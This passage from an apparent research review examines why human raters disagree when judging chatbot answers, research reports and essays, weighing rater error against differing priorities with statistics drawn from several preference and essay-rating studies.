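Their results also give a reason not to treat unusual votes as mistakes. When they ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, only 42 of the top 100 were errors. Methods that look for labels that are hard for a trained model to learn or predict found fewer errors, with 18 to 24 in the top 100, compared with about 15 for a random ranking. Pan and colleagues used a similar idea, with a different tool, to estimate noise in preference data.

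The procedure has weaknesses. An annotator who shares a misconception with everyone else will never see a reason to doubt it. An annotator may also give up a sound label after noticing that the others chose differently, or reject a badly worded reason while still believing the label is right.

Nobody appears to have tried this procedure on long answers. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested it only on short English texts. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models to write and judge the reasons, but on the same 500 items. This version is cheaper, and removing the errors it found from training data brought models closer to the spread of human labels than removing the errors humans found. But a language model can't withdraw a verdict on a rater's behalf, so this version loses the original's most useful feature for this purpose.

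Long answers would need a slightly different second round, because a reason for preferring one answer can be true without being decisive. For example, an answer may cover more causes and still be worse overall. Researchers would have to ask raters whether each reason is correct and whether they would still choose the same answer. As with the two physicists earlier, a rater who changes the verdict after learning something has probably made an error, and one who keeps it probably has different priorities. A rater who changes the verdict without learning anything new from the reasons probably had no settled preference. Xu and colleagues' experts had already written the reasons, and having every expert in the field judge every reason for the 23 pairs that divided them would have taken only about 150 judgements.

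## What raters disagree about and how their weights differ

Showing raters the same pair of answers twice can reveal a lasting disagreement, but not what it is about. Some researchers therefore examine disputed pairs for the differences that split the raters. Others estimate how much weight each rater gives to each aspect of an answer. Estimating weights is a stricter test of the view that raters have different priorities, because the weights should predict which answer each rater will choose next.

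### Disputed pairs of chatbot answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual raters' judgments from two large preference datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could call a tie or say that one answer was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between two answers' scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They included the disputed pairs that NVIDIA had left out of its original release.

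Agreement between raters was low in both datasets. Cohen's kappa, weighted to give partial credit for near misses, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. This definition covered 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had significant preferences for opposite answers on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

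These shares depend partly on how many people rate each pair. If each rater independently had a 90% chance of choosing the same one of the two answers, panels of three would split on 27% of pairs and panels of four on 34%. A dataset can therefore have a larger share of disputed pairs simply because more people rated each pair.

To classify the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of them then labelled another 50 pairs from each. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was just under 0.6, which is respectable given that several causes could apply to one pair. The six categories that don't involve refusals are:

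| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | Is a gold or silver necklace a better gift? One answer has 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two styles of hot pot, as a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
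| Errors in an answer | Asked for a way to find a generator of a mathematical group, one answer suggests a method for finding prime numbers | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, pitched at different levels | 10% | 10% |

The percentages add up to more than 100% because causes can overlap. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues say factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than raters' mistakes.

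Even if every label were right, some of that 75% would not be a difference in weights. Two people with the same priorities can disagree about the database server because they understood the request differently, and raters may likewise understand "helpful" differently. The items also include many ordinary chat requests. People can reasonably have different tastes in comic verse, but that is weak evidence of how they would compare two explanations of kidney disease.

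### Inferring the cause from the answers

Zhang and colleagues assigned the causes of disagreement themselves, without asking the raters. A rater comparing a 356-word answer with a 53-word one may have chosen the short answer because the long one contained a dubious claim about gold, or chosen the long one because it was on the left. Anyone who sees the split vote will naturally blame length instead.

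The percentages also lack a comparison group, because Zhang and colleagues applied the categories only to pairs that raters disagreed on. Two chatbot answers nearly always differ somewhat in length. If the answers differed just as much in 40% of the pairs that raters agreed on, verbosity would explain little of the disagreement about the others.

The "errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, not mistakes by the raters. Zhang and colleagues explain that some raters may miss such a mistake, while others may notice it and think it matters less. Missing it would be rater error, and giving it less weight would be a difference in priorities. Raters can also misread an answer in any category, including verbosity. So the figures of 14% and 24% don't measure how much disagreement comes from rater error or set an upper limit on it. They are also rough. Even if the 24% came from 100 pairs, its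 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 33%.

Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that fits poorly with their conclusion. HelpSteer2 reported that a person's score for an answer's correctness agreed almost perfectly with the same person's score for its overall quality. If so, two raters who prefer different answers will usually also disagree about which is more correct. They may really disagree about the facts, in which case at least one of them is often wrong. Or each may form an overall impression first, perhaps because of length or format, and let it influence the score for correctness. In either case, the scores don't fit the simple picture in which raters agree about every aspect and differ only in how much weight they give each one.

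The taxonomy is best read as a plausible list of things people have different tastes in. It can't show how much of the disagreement comes from each.

### Weights and ideal amounts

Verbosity combines completeness and concision, which the weighted-sum model treats as separate aspects. Raters may choose the long answer about necklaces because they want completeness, or the short one because they want concision. But the model assumes that more of a good quality is always better, and few people want the longest or shortest possible answer.

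Wang and Engelhard (2019), in *Exploring the Impersonal Judgments and Personal Preferences of Raters in Rater-Mediated Assessments*, distinguish impersonal judgments from personal preferences. In an impersonal judgment, every rater should give a better performance a higher score. For personal preferences, they explore "unfolding" models, in which each rater has an ideal point and likes something less the further it is from that point in either direction.

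Suppose raters care only about length. A rater whose ideal is 150 words will choose the 53-word answer about necklaces, which misses the ideal by 97 words, over the 356-word answer, which misses it by 206. A rater whose ideal is 250 words will choose the longer answer. The preference switches at an ideal of about 205 words, halfway between the two lengths. Both raters would choose a 200-word answer over one with 2,000 words. A researcher who saw only one of these comparisons could conclude that the raters had opposite tastes in length or that they agreed, depending on which comparison it was.

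A single fitted weight for length can't describe a rater who wants an answer to add detail up to a point and then stop. Such a rater may look inconsistent, although one fixed preference explains every choice.

### Disagreement depends on the answers people compare

The four refusal categories show how much a dataset's contents affect what raters disagree about. In MultiPref, 16% of the disputed pairs involved a refusal on safety grounds, and in 20% both answers refused, but in different ways. Both figures were zero in HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, so its raters had far more refusals to disagree about.

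Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that a dataset can measure a preference for some quality only if the two answers in a pair differ in that quality. They compared PRISM with Community Alignment, another dataset in which people talked to chatbots about values, with the same instructions for starting a conversation. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to produce four answers with diverse values, and they differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

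Raters often disagree about verbosity partly because chatbots often produce answers of different lengths. If a developer made every answer the same length, other causes of disagreement would presumably become the most common, even though the raters' priorities hadn't changed.

### Experts who rank research reports

Hwang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, studied answers much longer than most chatbot replies. Six AI systems wrote reports with citations to answer research questions in computer science. Five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, compared the reports. Four of the five specialised in computer science, and the other was a mathematician who had annotated computer science texts before.

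For each question, an expert spent 45–50 minutes reading three reports by different systems and giving them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. The experts were told to use their own preferences. Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, which gave 600 pairs of reports (three per question) with two verdicts each.

The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs. If wins for either report and ties were equally common, raters choosing at random would agree on 33%, which would make kappa about 0.33. The 600 pairs also provide less evidence than 600 independent verdicts would, because each ranking produces three verdicts, and an expert who prefers A to B and B to C has to prefer A to C.

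Much of the disagreement was about whether either report was better. In the 55.0% agreement figure, a pair counts as a disagreement when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Hwang and colleagues say that giving half credit in these cases raises agreement to 82.9%, but the method as described could raise it to at most 77.5%, because the experts disagreed on 45% of the pairs and half credit could add no more than 22.5 points.

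The higher figure would make sense if Hwang and colleagues had given full credit for these one-sided ties. One-sided ties would then make up 27.9% of all pairs, and the experts would have picked opposite winners on another 17.1%. If Hwang and colleagues had instead excluded one-sided ties, the experts would have picked opposite winners on about 11% of all pairs. On either reading, two experts rarely had clearly opposed preferences. They more often disagreed about whether a difference was large enough to matter. That could come from different weights, but also from different habits in using ties.

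Agreement also depended on which systems the experts compared. They agreed 73.1% of the time when comparing reports from the systems they ranked first and last overall, but only 55.3% of the time when comparing reports from the top two. If the systems appeared equally often, each figure comes from about 40 pairs, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because a system is more likely to finish first or last when experts agree about it.

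All three views of disagreement predict more agreement when one report is clearly better, so the result is more useful as a warning about comparing studies than as evidence for any one view. Hwang and colleagues list agreement figures of 68% and 84% from other studies of AI-written research reports. They suggest that their own figure is lower partly because of how they counted ties and partly because several of their systems were close in quality.

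### Comparing each expert's ranking with their own scores

In another part of the study, the experts scored separate aspects of the reports before ranking them. They marked irrelevant passages and rated how fully each report covered what they expected. They then picked five to eight central claims and checked whether the cited sources supported them. They also rated qualities such as organisation and flow. The task took about 90 minutes for three reports.

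Four of the experts each did this for five questions in or near their own field. Later, all five experts did it for five questions they had written themselves, on topics they knew very well.

The experts' rankings were related to different aspects of the reports. One expert, whom Hwang and colleagues call FancyFox, tended to prefer reports that FancyFox had scored highly for relevance and coverage. Another, WoolyCat, tended to prefer reports that were more relevant and whose citations better supported their claims. Qualities such as organisation mattered more to some experts than to others. The aspects related to the rankings still varied between experts when Hwang and colleagues used a language model's scores instead of the experts' own. They conclude that the experts' preferences differ largely because each expert has their own idea of what makes an answer good.

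This design doesn't rely on people explaining their choices, so it avoids a weakness in the written reasons that Xu and colleagues collected. It also deals with some kinds of rater error. If FancyFox fails to notice that a citation is irrelevant, FancyFox's own citation score will be too high as well. The comparison therefore measures how an expert's ranking relates to what that expert believed about the reports, even if the belief was wrong.

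However, four of the experts compared only 30 pairs of reports each, and the fifth compared only 15, so the estimates for each expert are uncertain. For example, an ordinary correlation of 0.4 between an expert's preferences and one aspect would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.66 with 30 independent pairs, and from about −0.14 to 0.76 with 15. The true uncertainty is greater because the pairs came in threes and so were not independent.

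With so few pairs, experts would appear to have different priorities even if they had the same ones. If all five gave four aspects equal weight, chance would decide which aspect looked most important for each expert, and all five would seem to favour the same one less than once in 250 times.

The experts also judged different questions, which could make their weights look different even if they were identical. FancyFox may have seen reports that all had sound citations but differed a lot in coverage, so coverage would better predict FancyFox's rankings. Citations would better predict WoolyCat's rankings if the reports WoolyCat saw all had good coverage but differed a lot in their citations. Scoring the aspects before ranking the reports could also have affected the rankings, because an expert who has just spent half an hour checking citations may give them more weight than usual.

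The larger gap is that the study didn't collect aspect scores when two experts ranked the same reports. Only one expert judged each report in the part that did collect those scores. So Hwang and colleagues can't check whether the experts' apparent weights explain their disagreements. To do that, they would need to estimate FancyFox's and WoolyCat's weights from one set of reports, have both experts judge a new set, and see whether the weights predicted each expert's choices.

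Cost is probably the main obstacle. It takes about 100 independent choices to estimate, within ten percentage points, how often an expert chooses the more complete of two reports. That is 50 rankings if ranking three reports counts as two choices. At 90 minutes each, the rankings would take 75 hours, which would cost about $2,300 per expert at the study's average pay of $31 an hour.

### Experts who asked the question themselves

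In the follow-up by Hwang and colleagues, experts reconsidered 151 of their disagreements with a language model about relevance, all from the 20 questions on which the expert's overall verdicts had differed most from the model's. The results give some idea of when experts see a difference as a matter of opinion.

Experts judging their own questions switched to the model's answer less often than the others did, and more often called the difference subjective. If the 151 cases were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about four times in 1,000. But the cases came from 20 questions and five people, so the evidence is weaker than that.

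Hwang and colleagues attribute this to expertise, since experts who knew the topic less well had more to learn from the model's reasoning. Another explanation is that the person who asked a question knows what they wanted from the answer. A passage on the history of a technique may be relevant to most readers but useless to someone who has worked with it for ten years. An expert who calls such a difference subjective may mean that the passage would suit a different reader. If this explanation is right, knowing the reader matters as much as knowing the subject, and a beginner who had asked the question would behave the same way.

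The follow-up compared each expert with a language model, not with another expert, so it can't show that two experts would see their disagreements with each other as subjective.

### Schools of thought among essay markers

Education researchers looked for groups of raters with shared priorities long before language models existed. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) calculated how closely 20 readers' marks on 38 essays matched, then used factor analysis, which can find groups of readers whose marks rise and fall together. They found that the readers had a good deal in common. They also found signs of three "schools of thought", but warned that these were weak and might be due to chance.

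Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, asked 53 readers to grade 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers included English teachers, scientists, lawyers, editors and business executives, and they were given no standards or criteria. On a nine-grade scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, so one reader's grades accounted for only about 10% of the variation in another's.

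Factor analysis revealed five schools of thought among the readers, each giving most attention to a different aspect: ideas, form, style, mechanics or wording. The weighted-sum model predicts groups like these, because readers who give the same aspect a high weight should tend to rank papers similarly.

Occupation seems to have mattered less than one might expect, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with others in their own field. The simplest explanation is that the English teachers' grades had less random variation, which would raise their correlation with everyone else's. The pattern would be hard to explain if lawyers and scientists each had their own strong shared standard.

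The schools of thought explained only a limited part of the differences in grades. More than half of the variability came from random error or preferences peculiar to one reader. The rest included a "substantial core" of agreement about general merit as well as the differences between schools. Diederich and colleagues grouped random error with personal preferences, so their figure doesn't show how much of that variability would have stayed the same if the readers had graded the papers again.

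Even with such low correlations, averaging would have produced fairly steady grades. The standard formula for the reliability of an average is:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of readers and r is the typical correlation between two of them. With r at 0.31, the average grades of two panels of five readers would have a correlation of about 0.69, and those of two panels of 53 about 0.96. As with the grades for the cystic fibrosis answers, a steady average doesn't show that the readers shared a standard. The average would partly reflect how many readers from each school of thought the researchers had recruited. If they had hired mostly readers who cared about mechanics, papers with good grammar would have scored higher.

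Later researchers estimated weights for individual raters and then grouped the raters. In *Weighting Patterns and Rater Variability*, Cai (2012) studied 126 raters of an English speaking test, using regression to find the weights that best reproduced each rater's overall judgements. Cai then sorted the raters into those who put more weight on form, those who put more on content, and those who balanced the two. In a follow-up, raters of each type explained their decisions as they rated real performances, and their explanations also differed by type.

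The types may still be just a convenient way to describe raters. Clustering software will find groups even if weights vary smoothly from one extreme to the other, just as it could divide people into tall, medium and short. We would also expect a smooth range to produce a balanced group in the middle. This makes little practical difference for long answers, since raters can disagree whether or not their weights fall into types, but it is a reason not to assume that a new rater will belong to one of a few known types.

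Language testers also have a reason to separate differences in weights from differences in severity, or level noise. Eckes's *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (2005) found that raters of a German test differed strongly in severity but were fairly consistent in their overall ratings. His *Rater Types in Writing Performance Assessments* (2008) classifies raters into types, and a 2012 sequel connects how raters think about criteria with how they score.

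The essay studies make it more likely that raters of long answers have different priorities, because long answers, like essays, are prose with several qualities to judge. But Diederich and colleagues studied how people grade when nobody controls how they do it. Student essays are also meant to show the writer's ability, while long answers are meant to help the person who asked, so a reader who cares most about mechanics in a student's essay might hardly notice punctuation in an explanation of baldness.

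### Predicting a rater's next choice

Movva and colleagues estimated individual weights from some of a person's choices and tested them on that person's other choices, which the expert study couldn't do. They used software to find the aspects instead of choosing them in advance. One program turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A second program, called a sparse autoencoder, learned to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. A language model then read examples of each feature and described it in words, such as "uses emojis".

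The features are somewhat related to the reasons raters give. Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices, and a language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature that applied to the pair, compared with 33% for the same number of features that didn't apply.

Movva and colleagues then looked for features that mattered more to some people than to others. For each feature, they used a formula of this kind:

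A's lead for a given rater = constant + (rater's weight × difference in the feature) + (weight for length × difference in length)

A's lead here is r_A − r_B from the Bradley-Terry formula, except that it can now differ between raters. The formula here assumes that raters' weights for a feature follow a bell curve. The average weight shows what raters generally prefer, and the standard deviation shows how much their preferences differ.

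Raters differed most over whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists. The standard deviation of their weights on this feature was 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. Most people preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. These results, which are based on raters' own choices across many pairs, support Zhang and colleagues' finding that format is a common source of disagreement.

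If the 18% comes from the bell curve, the average weight must be about −0.38. When two answers are otherwise evenly matched but A uses paragraphs more than B by one standard deviation of that feature, an average rater would choose A about 41% of the time. A rater whose weight is one standard deviation below average would choose A 31% of the time, and one whose weight is one standard deviation above average would do so 51% of the time. Raters can thus have clearly different weights and still often make the same choice.

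To test whether these weights predict new choices, Movva and colleagues first fitted a common set of weights to people who had rated relatively few conversations. For each person who had rated more, they adjusted the common weight for paragraphs using up to 16 of that person's conversations, then predicted the person's choices in the rest.

The individual weights predicted new choices slightly better than the common ones. With 16 conversations per person, they improved AUC by up to 1.1%. AUC is the chance that the model gives A a higher probability of winning in a randomly chosen pair where A won than in one where B won. The gain was statistically significant and grew as the researchers used more conversations. They needed fewer when they picked conversations whose answers differed most in format.

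This is good evidence that at least one difference in weights is stable. It is stronger than the similar result from PluriHarms, because a rater's habit of giving high scores can't affect a choice between two answers.

It is less clear what the small gain means. Movva and colleagues adjusted the weight of only one feature, and the two answers in most pairs probably didn't differ much in it. Sixteen conversations is also a small sample, and starting from the common value pulls each estimate towards the average. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that methods that adjust everything at once may do better, though these are harder to interpret. But this was the most divisive feature they found. The weights of the others varied at most about half as much from person to person, so adjusting them one by one would probably add less.

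The study also doesn't measure the weights that matter most for long answers to factual questions. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate people's choices there. They also doubt that their numerical representation of an answer captures whether it is correct. Their finding that some people reliably prefer paragraphs therefore doesn't show that some people reliably put completeness ahead of factuality.

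A single weight per person may be too simple. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) criticises such methods for typically using the same weights for every question. The same person may want a list for assembling a bookshelf and paragraphs for a letter of condolence. Movva and colleagues' results hint at this, because the second most divisive feature was whether the answer to a request for a draft came as prose or as an outline or template. If weights change with the question in a regular way, a person can have stable priorities and still look inconsistent in a model that allows only one weight. Estimating those priorities would take many more choices from each person, across several kinds of question.

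## Whether clearer questions and separate aspects raise agreement

Researchers can test the priorities view without estimating anyone's weights by asking raters about one aspect at a time. Raters who differ only in their weights see the same merits and faults, so they should agree on which answer is more complete and which is more accurate, and disagree only about which is better overall. The two raters in the first weighted-sum example would do this, because their scores for each answer matched on every aspect but they chose different answers.

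If raters also disagree about single aspects, differences in how they weight the aspects can't be the only cause. One rater may have misread the answer. They may define the aspect differently, as the two economists seemed to do with completeness. Or they may use the scale differently, so that one rater's 4 is another's 3.

Where raters agree least can also indicate why they disagree. If they weight the aspects differently, they should disagree most about the overall verdict. If they share the same weights but make unrelated mistakes about each aspect, they may well disagree least about the overall verdict, because some of the mistakes cancel out.

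An unclear question complicates the test because raters who imagine different readers may disagree about completeness too. For example, a child who asks about toll roads needs different information than a driver does.

### Telling raters who is asking

An answer to "Is coffee good for you?" that dwells on antioxidants could be fine for someone with normal blood pressure and bad for someone with high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested whether raters agree more when they know such details about the asker. They took 1,881 requests that three language models all judged to need more context. For each request, the models wrote follow-up questions, such as "Do you have hypertension?", with a set of possible replies. A model then picked one reply to each question, which produced an imaginary asker with about nine known details.

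Human raters compared answers from three pairs of 2024 models, with 100 requests per pair and three raters per request. They could choose either answer or call a tie. Malaviya and colleagues measured how often a verdict matched the majority verdict on the same request. Their figures also imply how often two raters gave the same verdict, which is shown in brackets:

| Models compared | No details | Details for raters only | Details for raters and models |
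| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% (47%) | 75% (52%) | 76% (55%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66% (39%) | 71% (48%) | 75% (53%) |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71% (48%) | 74% (51%) | 74% (53%) |

The first figure in each cell overstates agreement, because a two-to-one split counts as 67% and three different verdicts count as 33%. The figures in brackets show that two raters who knew around nine things about the asker still gave different verdicts roughly half the time.

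Agreement rose in every row, but for human raters only the 8.7-point increase for Claude and Llama, when both raters and models had the details, is statistically significant. The middle column isolates the effect of a clearer question better, because the models still wrote their answers without the details, and agreement there rose by 2.7 to 5.3 points. Agreement rose more for LLM judges, by about 3 to 11 points, and all of their increases were significant.

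Even the middle column doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the asker. Raters who saw the details first had to mark whether each answer satisfied each detail before choosing between the answers. Some of the gain may come from working through a checklist, as Fan and colleagues' raters did. Agreement with the majority was higher, at 77% to 83%, on requests where one answer satisfied more of the details than the other, but this is unsurprising because the raters had just checked those details.

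The details also changed the reasons raters gave. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the written justifications by whether they were about surface qualities, such as style and length, or content, such as relevance and correctness. The share about surface qualities fell by 5 to 7 percentage points when raters had the details. Part of this drop came from the sorting method, which counted satisfying the details as content, a reason that raters without the details couldn't give.

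Context can change a ranking, as it did for Gemini and GPT-4o. Without the details, a majority of human raters preferred Gemini on 49% of requests and GPT-4o on 40%, leaving out requests with no majority. When both the raters and the models had the details, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. This was apparently because GPT-4o made better use of the details in its answers, not because the raters knew more. When only the raters had the details, Gemini still led by 51% to 41%, and the leader stayed the same in the other two pairs. By contrast, giving the details only to LLM judges changed the winner in all three pairs.

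Missing information also seems to make physicians disagree more often. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied physicians' judgments of whether chatbot replies to medical conversations met written criteria. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high in cases where more information could have reduced uncertainty. If physicians disagreed on 20% of other cases, they would disagree on about 39% of these. Genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference, with an odds ratio of 1.01.

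However, this reducible uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation, 82%, lay between individual cases, and neither the case features that Borgohain and Mariathas examined nor the physicians' specialties explained much of it. Together with the modest gains in Malaviya and colleagues' study, this suggests that clearer questions would remove some disagreement, but not most of it. The disagreement that remains among the physicians can't easily be explained by how they weigh completeness against concision, because each verdict was about a single criterion.

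### Disagreement about completeness alone

Raters can disagree about one aspect of an answer even when they have everything they need to judge it. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues gave crowd workers a news article, a question about it and an answer, usually from one of OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-4 models. Five workers rated each answer as complete or as missing minor, major or all information, and explained their choice. They judged the answer against the article, so they didn't need to be experts.

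With the last three labels merged into one, Fleiss's kappa was 0.328. About 67% of the labels were "complete", so two workers would agree 56% of the time by chance, and the kappa corresponds to agreement about 70% of the time. The workers weren't weighing completeness against concision or anything else, so their disagreement can't come from weighting those aspects differently.

Carelessness is probably not the main cause either. Wadhwa and colleagues chose the eight workers through four qualifying rounds, and an independent judge found 87% of 630 sampled explanations plausible.

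The workers' explanations suggest that they often saw the same fault but labelled it differently. In one case, several noticed that an answer left out the article's sentences about sherpas who might not return, but the five workers disagreed about whether the missing information was minor or major.

Some workers were also stricter than others. One called 69% of a model's answers complete, and another only 43%. Even if these two had ranked the same answers in the same order, they could have agreed on at most 74% of the labels, for a kappa of about 0.51. Strictness doesn't affect a choice between two answers, so a kappa of 0.328 for labels doesn't mean people would disagree as much about which of two answers is more complete.

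Wadhwa and colleagues tried to put the labels on a common scale. They gave GPT-4 each worker's label and explanation, along with a rubric listing the points to deduct for each kind of omission, and had it produce a score from 0 to 100. The average rank correlation between workers barely changed, going from 0.33 to 0.32. This doesn't rule out different use of the scale as a cause of disagreement, because the method left the labels "complete" and "missing all" unchanged, and those made up 85% of all labels. A strict worker and a lenient one who disagreed about whether an answer was complete would mostly still disagree afterwards. Wadhwa and colleagues also weren't aiming for higher agreement, since they wanted to preserve real differences of opinion.

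Different priorities may well also explain why raters disagree about whether an omission is "minor" or "major". A worker who thinks the sherpas' return is central to the question will call its omission major, and one who thinks it is a side issue will call it minor. But if this is right, people who hold the priorities view can no longer predict that raters will agree on each aspect.

### Aspects that raters can and can't point to

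Raters agree much more on some aspects of an answer than on others. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, with three physicians rating each answer. Doctors had written a third of the answers, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had written the rest. When the physicians judged answers as a whole, their agreement (kappa) was 0.74 on correctness and 0.71 on relevance, but only 0.24 on whether the answer communicated risks.

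These figures aren't comparable with Wadhwa and colleagues' 0.328. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, however often raters use each label. Their kappa therefore doesn't fall when nearly all the verdicts are the same, as they were for correctness. This probably also explains part of the gap between the figures for correctness and risks.

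The rest may come from what the physicians had to look for. A rater who thinks an answer is wrong can point to the false sentence, but a rater judging whether it communicates risks has to work out what it should have said. Bologna and colleagues suggest that this is why agreement stayed low. Completeness is hard to judge for the same reason. Wadhwa and colleagues' workers at least had an article to compare the answer with, while raters of an ordinary long answer have to decide for themselves what it left out.

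Asking narrower questions raised agreement on only some aspects. When the physicians rated one sentence at a time, kappa for correctness rose to about 0.9. Kappa for relevance fell to about 0.3, presumably because whether a sentence is relevant often depends on the sentences around it. For risks, kappa was 0.27 or 0.43, depending on how Bologna and colleagues combined the ratings.

The sentence ratings also suggest that a rating of one aspect can reflect more than that aspect. The doctors' answers scored 0.78 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1 when judged as a whole, well below the two models' 0.92 and 0.93, but 0.99 when judged by sentence, at least as high as either model. The doctors' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians rating whole answers mistook length for substance. An answer can also mislead by omission even if every sentence is true,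 so the lower score wasn't necessarily a mistake. But if physicians do let their general impression affect their correctness ratings, disagreement about correctness may be disagreement about the whole answer, which makes the aspect-level test less decisive than it first appears.

### Why a total can be more reliable than its parts

Markers of student work often apply many narrow criteria. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) analysed 631 responses by German students who had searched online to answer a question in economics or medicine. The responses averaged around 1,000 characters, about the length of a long answer. Two to five trained raters marked each one, mostly with yes-or-no criteria such as whether it reached a clear conclusion or mentioned a particular treatment.

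Krippendorff's alpha reached about 0.67, the conventional minimum for tentatively acceptable agreement, on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and 5 of 31 in economics. Excluding each task's total score and the preliminary check that the student had made a serious attempt, the counts were 27 of 64 in medicine and none of 23 in economics. In one economics task, alpha for whether the response reached a conclusion was 0.035, barely above chance, apparently because one rater understood the criterion differently.

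Raters agreed more on total scores than on most single criteria. In economics, alpha for the totals ranged from 0.58 to 0.71, compared with a median of 0.37 for the 23 criteria. In medicine, alpha for the totals ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, but raters agreed almost perfectly on some simple checks, such as whether a student had listed a certain treatment.

None of the raters gave a holistic assessment, although Baumartz and colleagues infer that the raters agree more on one than on its parts. The total is an average of the criteria, calculated with the same weights for every rater. Two raters with opposite priorities would therefore have identical totals if they filled in the criteria identically.

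The totals were more reliable largely because adding up scores on several criteria raises reliability. The Spearman-Brown formula, used earlier for panels of essay readers, also works for criteria. The number of criteria replaces the number of readers, and the reliability of one criterion replaces the correlation between two readers. A criterion's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between responses. Six criteria, each with a reliability of 0.4, give a total with a reliability of (6 × 0.4) / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 0.8.

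Suppose that real differences between responses give the scores on each of six criteria a variance of 4, and that raters' mistakes add a variance of 6. Real differences then account for 4/10, or 0.4, of the variance in each score. If all six criteria measure the same quality, a good response scores higher on every one, and real differences give the sum of the six scores a variance of 6² × 4 = 144. If the mistakes on different criteria are unrelated, they partly cancel and add only 6 × 6 = 36. Real differences then account for 144/180, or 0.8, of the variance in the sum.

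This works only if the criteria are parallel, meaning they measure the same quality equally well and a rater's mistakes on one are unrelated to mistakes on another. If the six criteria measured six unrelated qualities, the real variance would be 6 × 4 = 24, and the total would be no more reliable than its parts. Real criteria usually fall in between. For the four economics tasks, the formula uses the average alpha to predict reliabilities of 0.73 to 0.83 for the totals, somewhat above the actual 0.58 to 0.71.

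We should therefore expect raters who have the same priorities, but often misjudge or misunderstand the details, to show low agreement on individual criteria and higher agreement on the total. This pattern doesn't show that raters would agree if simply asked which response was better.

### Essay raters who gave an overall score

In a better test, raters would judge overall quality themselves. In *ICLE++* (Li and Ng, 2024), two trained undergraduates scored each of 1,006 persuasive essays on ten traits, such as organisation and vocabulary, and separately on overall quality. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.755 for overall quality and between 0.602 and 0.668 for the traits. The raters therefore agreed most on overall quality, where giving the traits different weights should have made them disagree.

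This is fairly strong evidence that these raters had similar weights, but they had little chance to develop different ones. The rubric described what an essay needed for each overall score, and Li and Ng picked the six raters from more than 30 applicants because their practice scores were closest to the expected ones. Diederich and colleagues' essay readers, by contrast, had no criteria and agreed far less. Raters of long answers often resemble those readers more than they resemble Li and Ng's raters.

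Li and Ng also discussed the disagreements with their raters and found causes that they couldn't have learned from the scores alone. The raters' scores differed by more than half a point on 21% of essays for thesis clarity and 19% for adherence to the set topic, compared with 7% to 12% for the other traits. For thesis clarity, they disagreed about whether an essay should get a high score if its thesis is obvious but never stated. For adherence, they disagreed about topics with two parts, such as "The prison system is outdated. We should not punish criminals," because some raters gave a high score to an essay that covered only one part.

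Many of the smaller disagreements came from the scale. When an essay fell just short of a 3, some raters gave it 2.5 because it hadn't reached the standard, and others gave it 3 because that was the nearest score.

The instructions hadn't covered these questions, and the raters settled all of them by agreeing on a rule. Neither side had missed anything in the essay, so the disagreements weren't quite errors, but they weren't clear differences in priorities either. Instructions for rating long answers are usually much less detailed, so they probably leave out many more cases.

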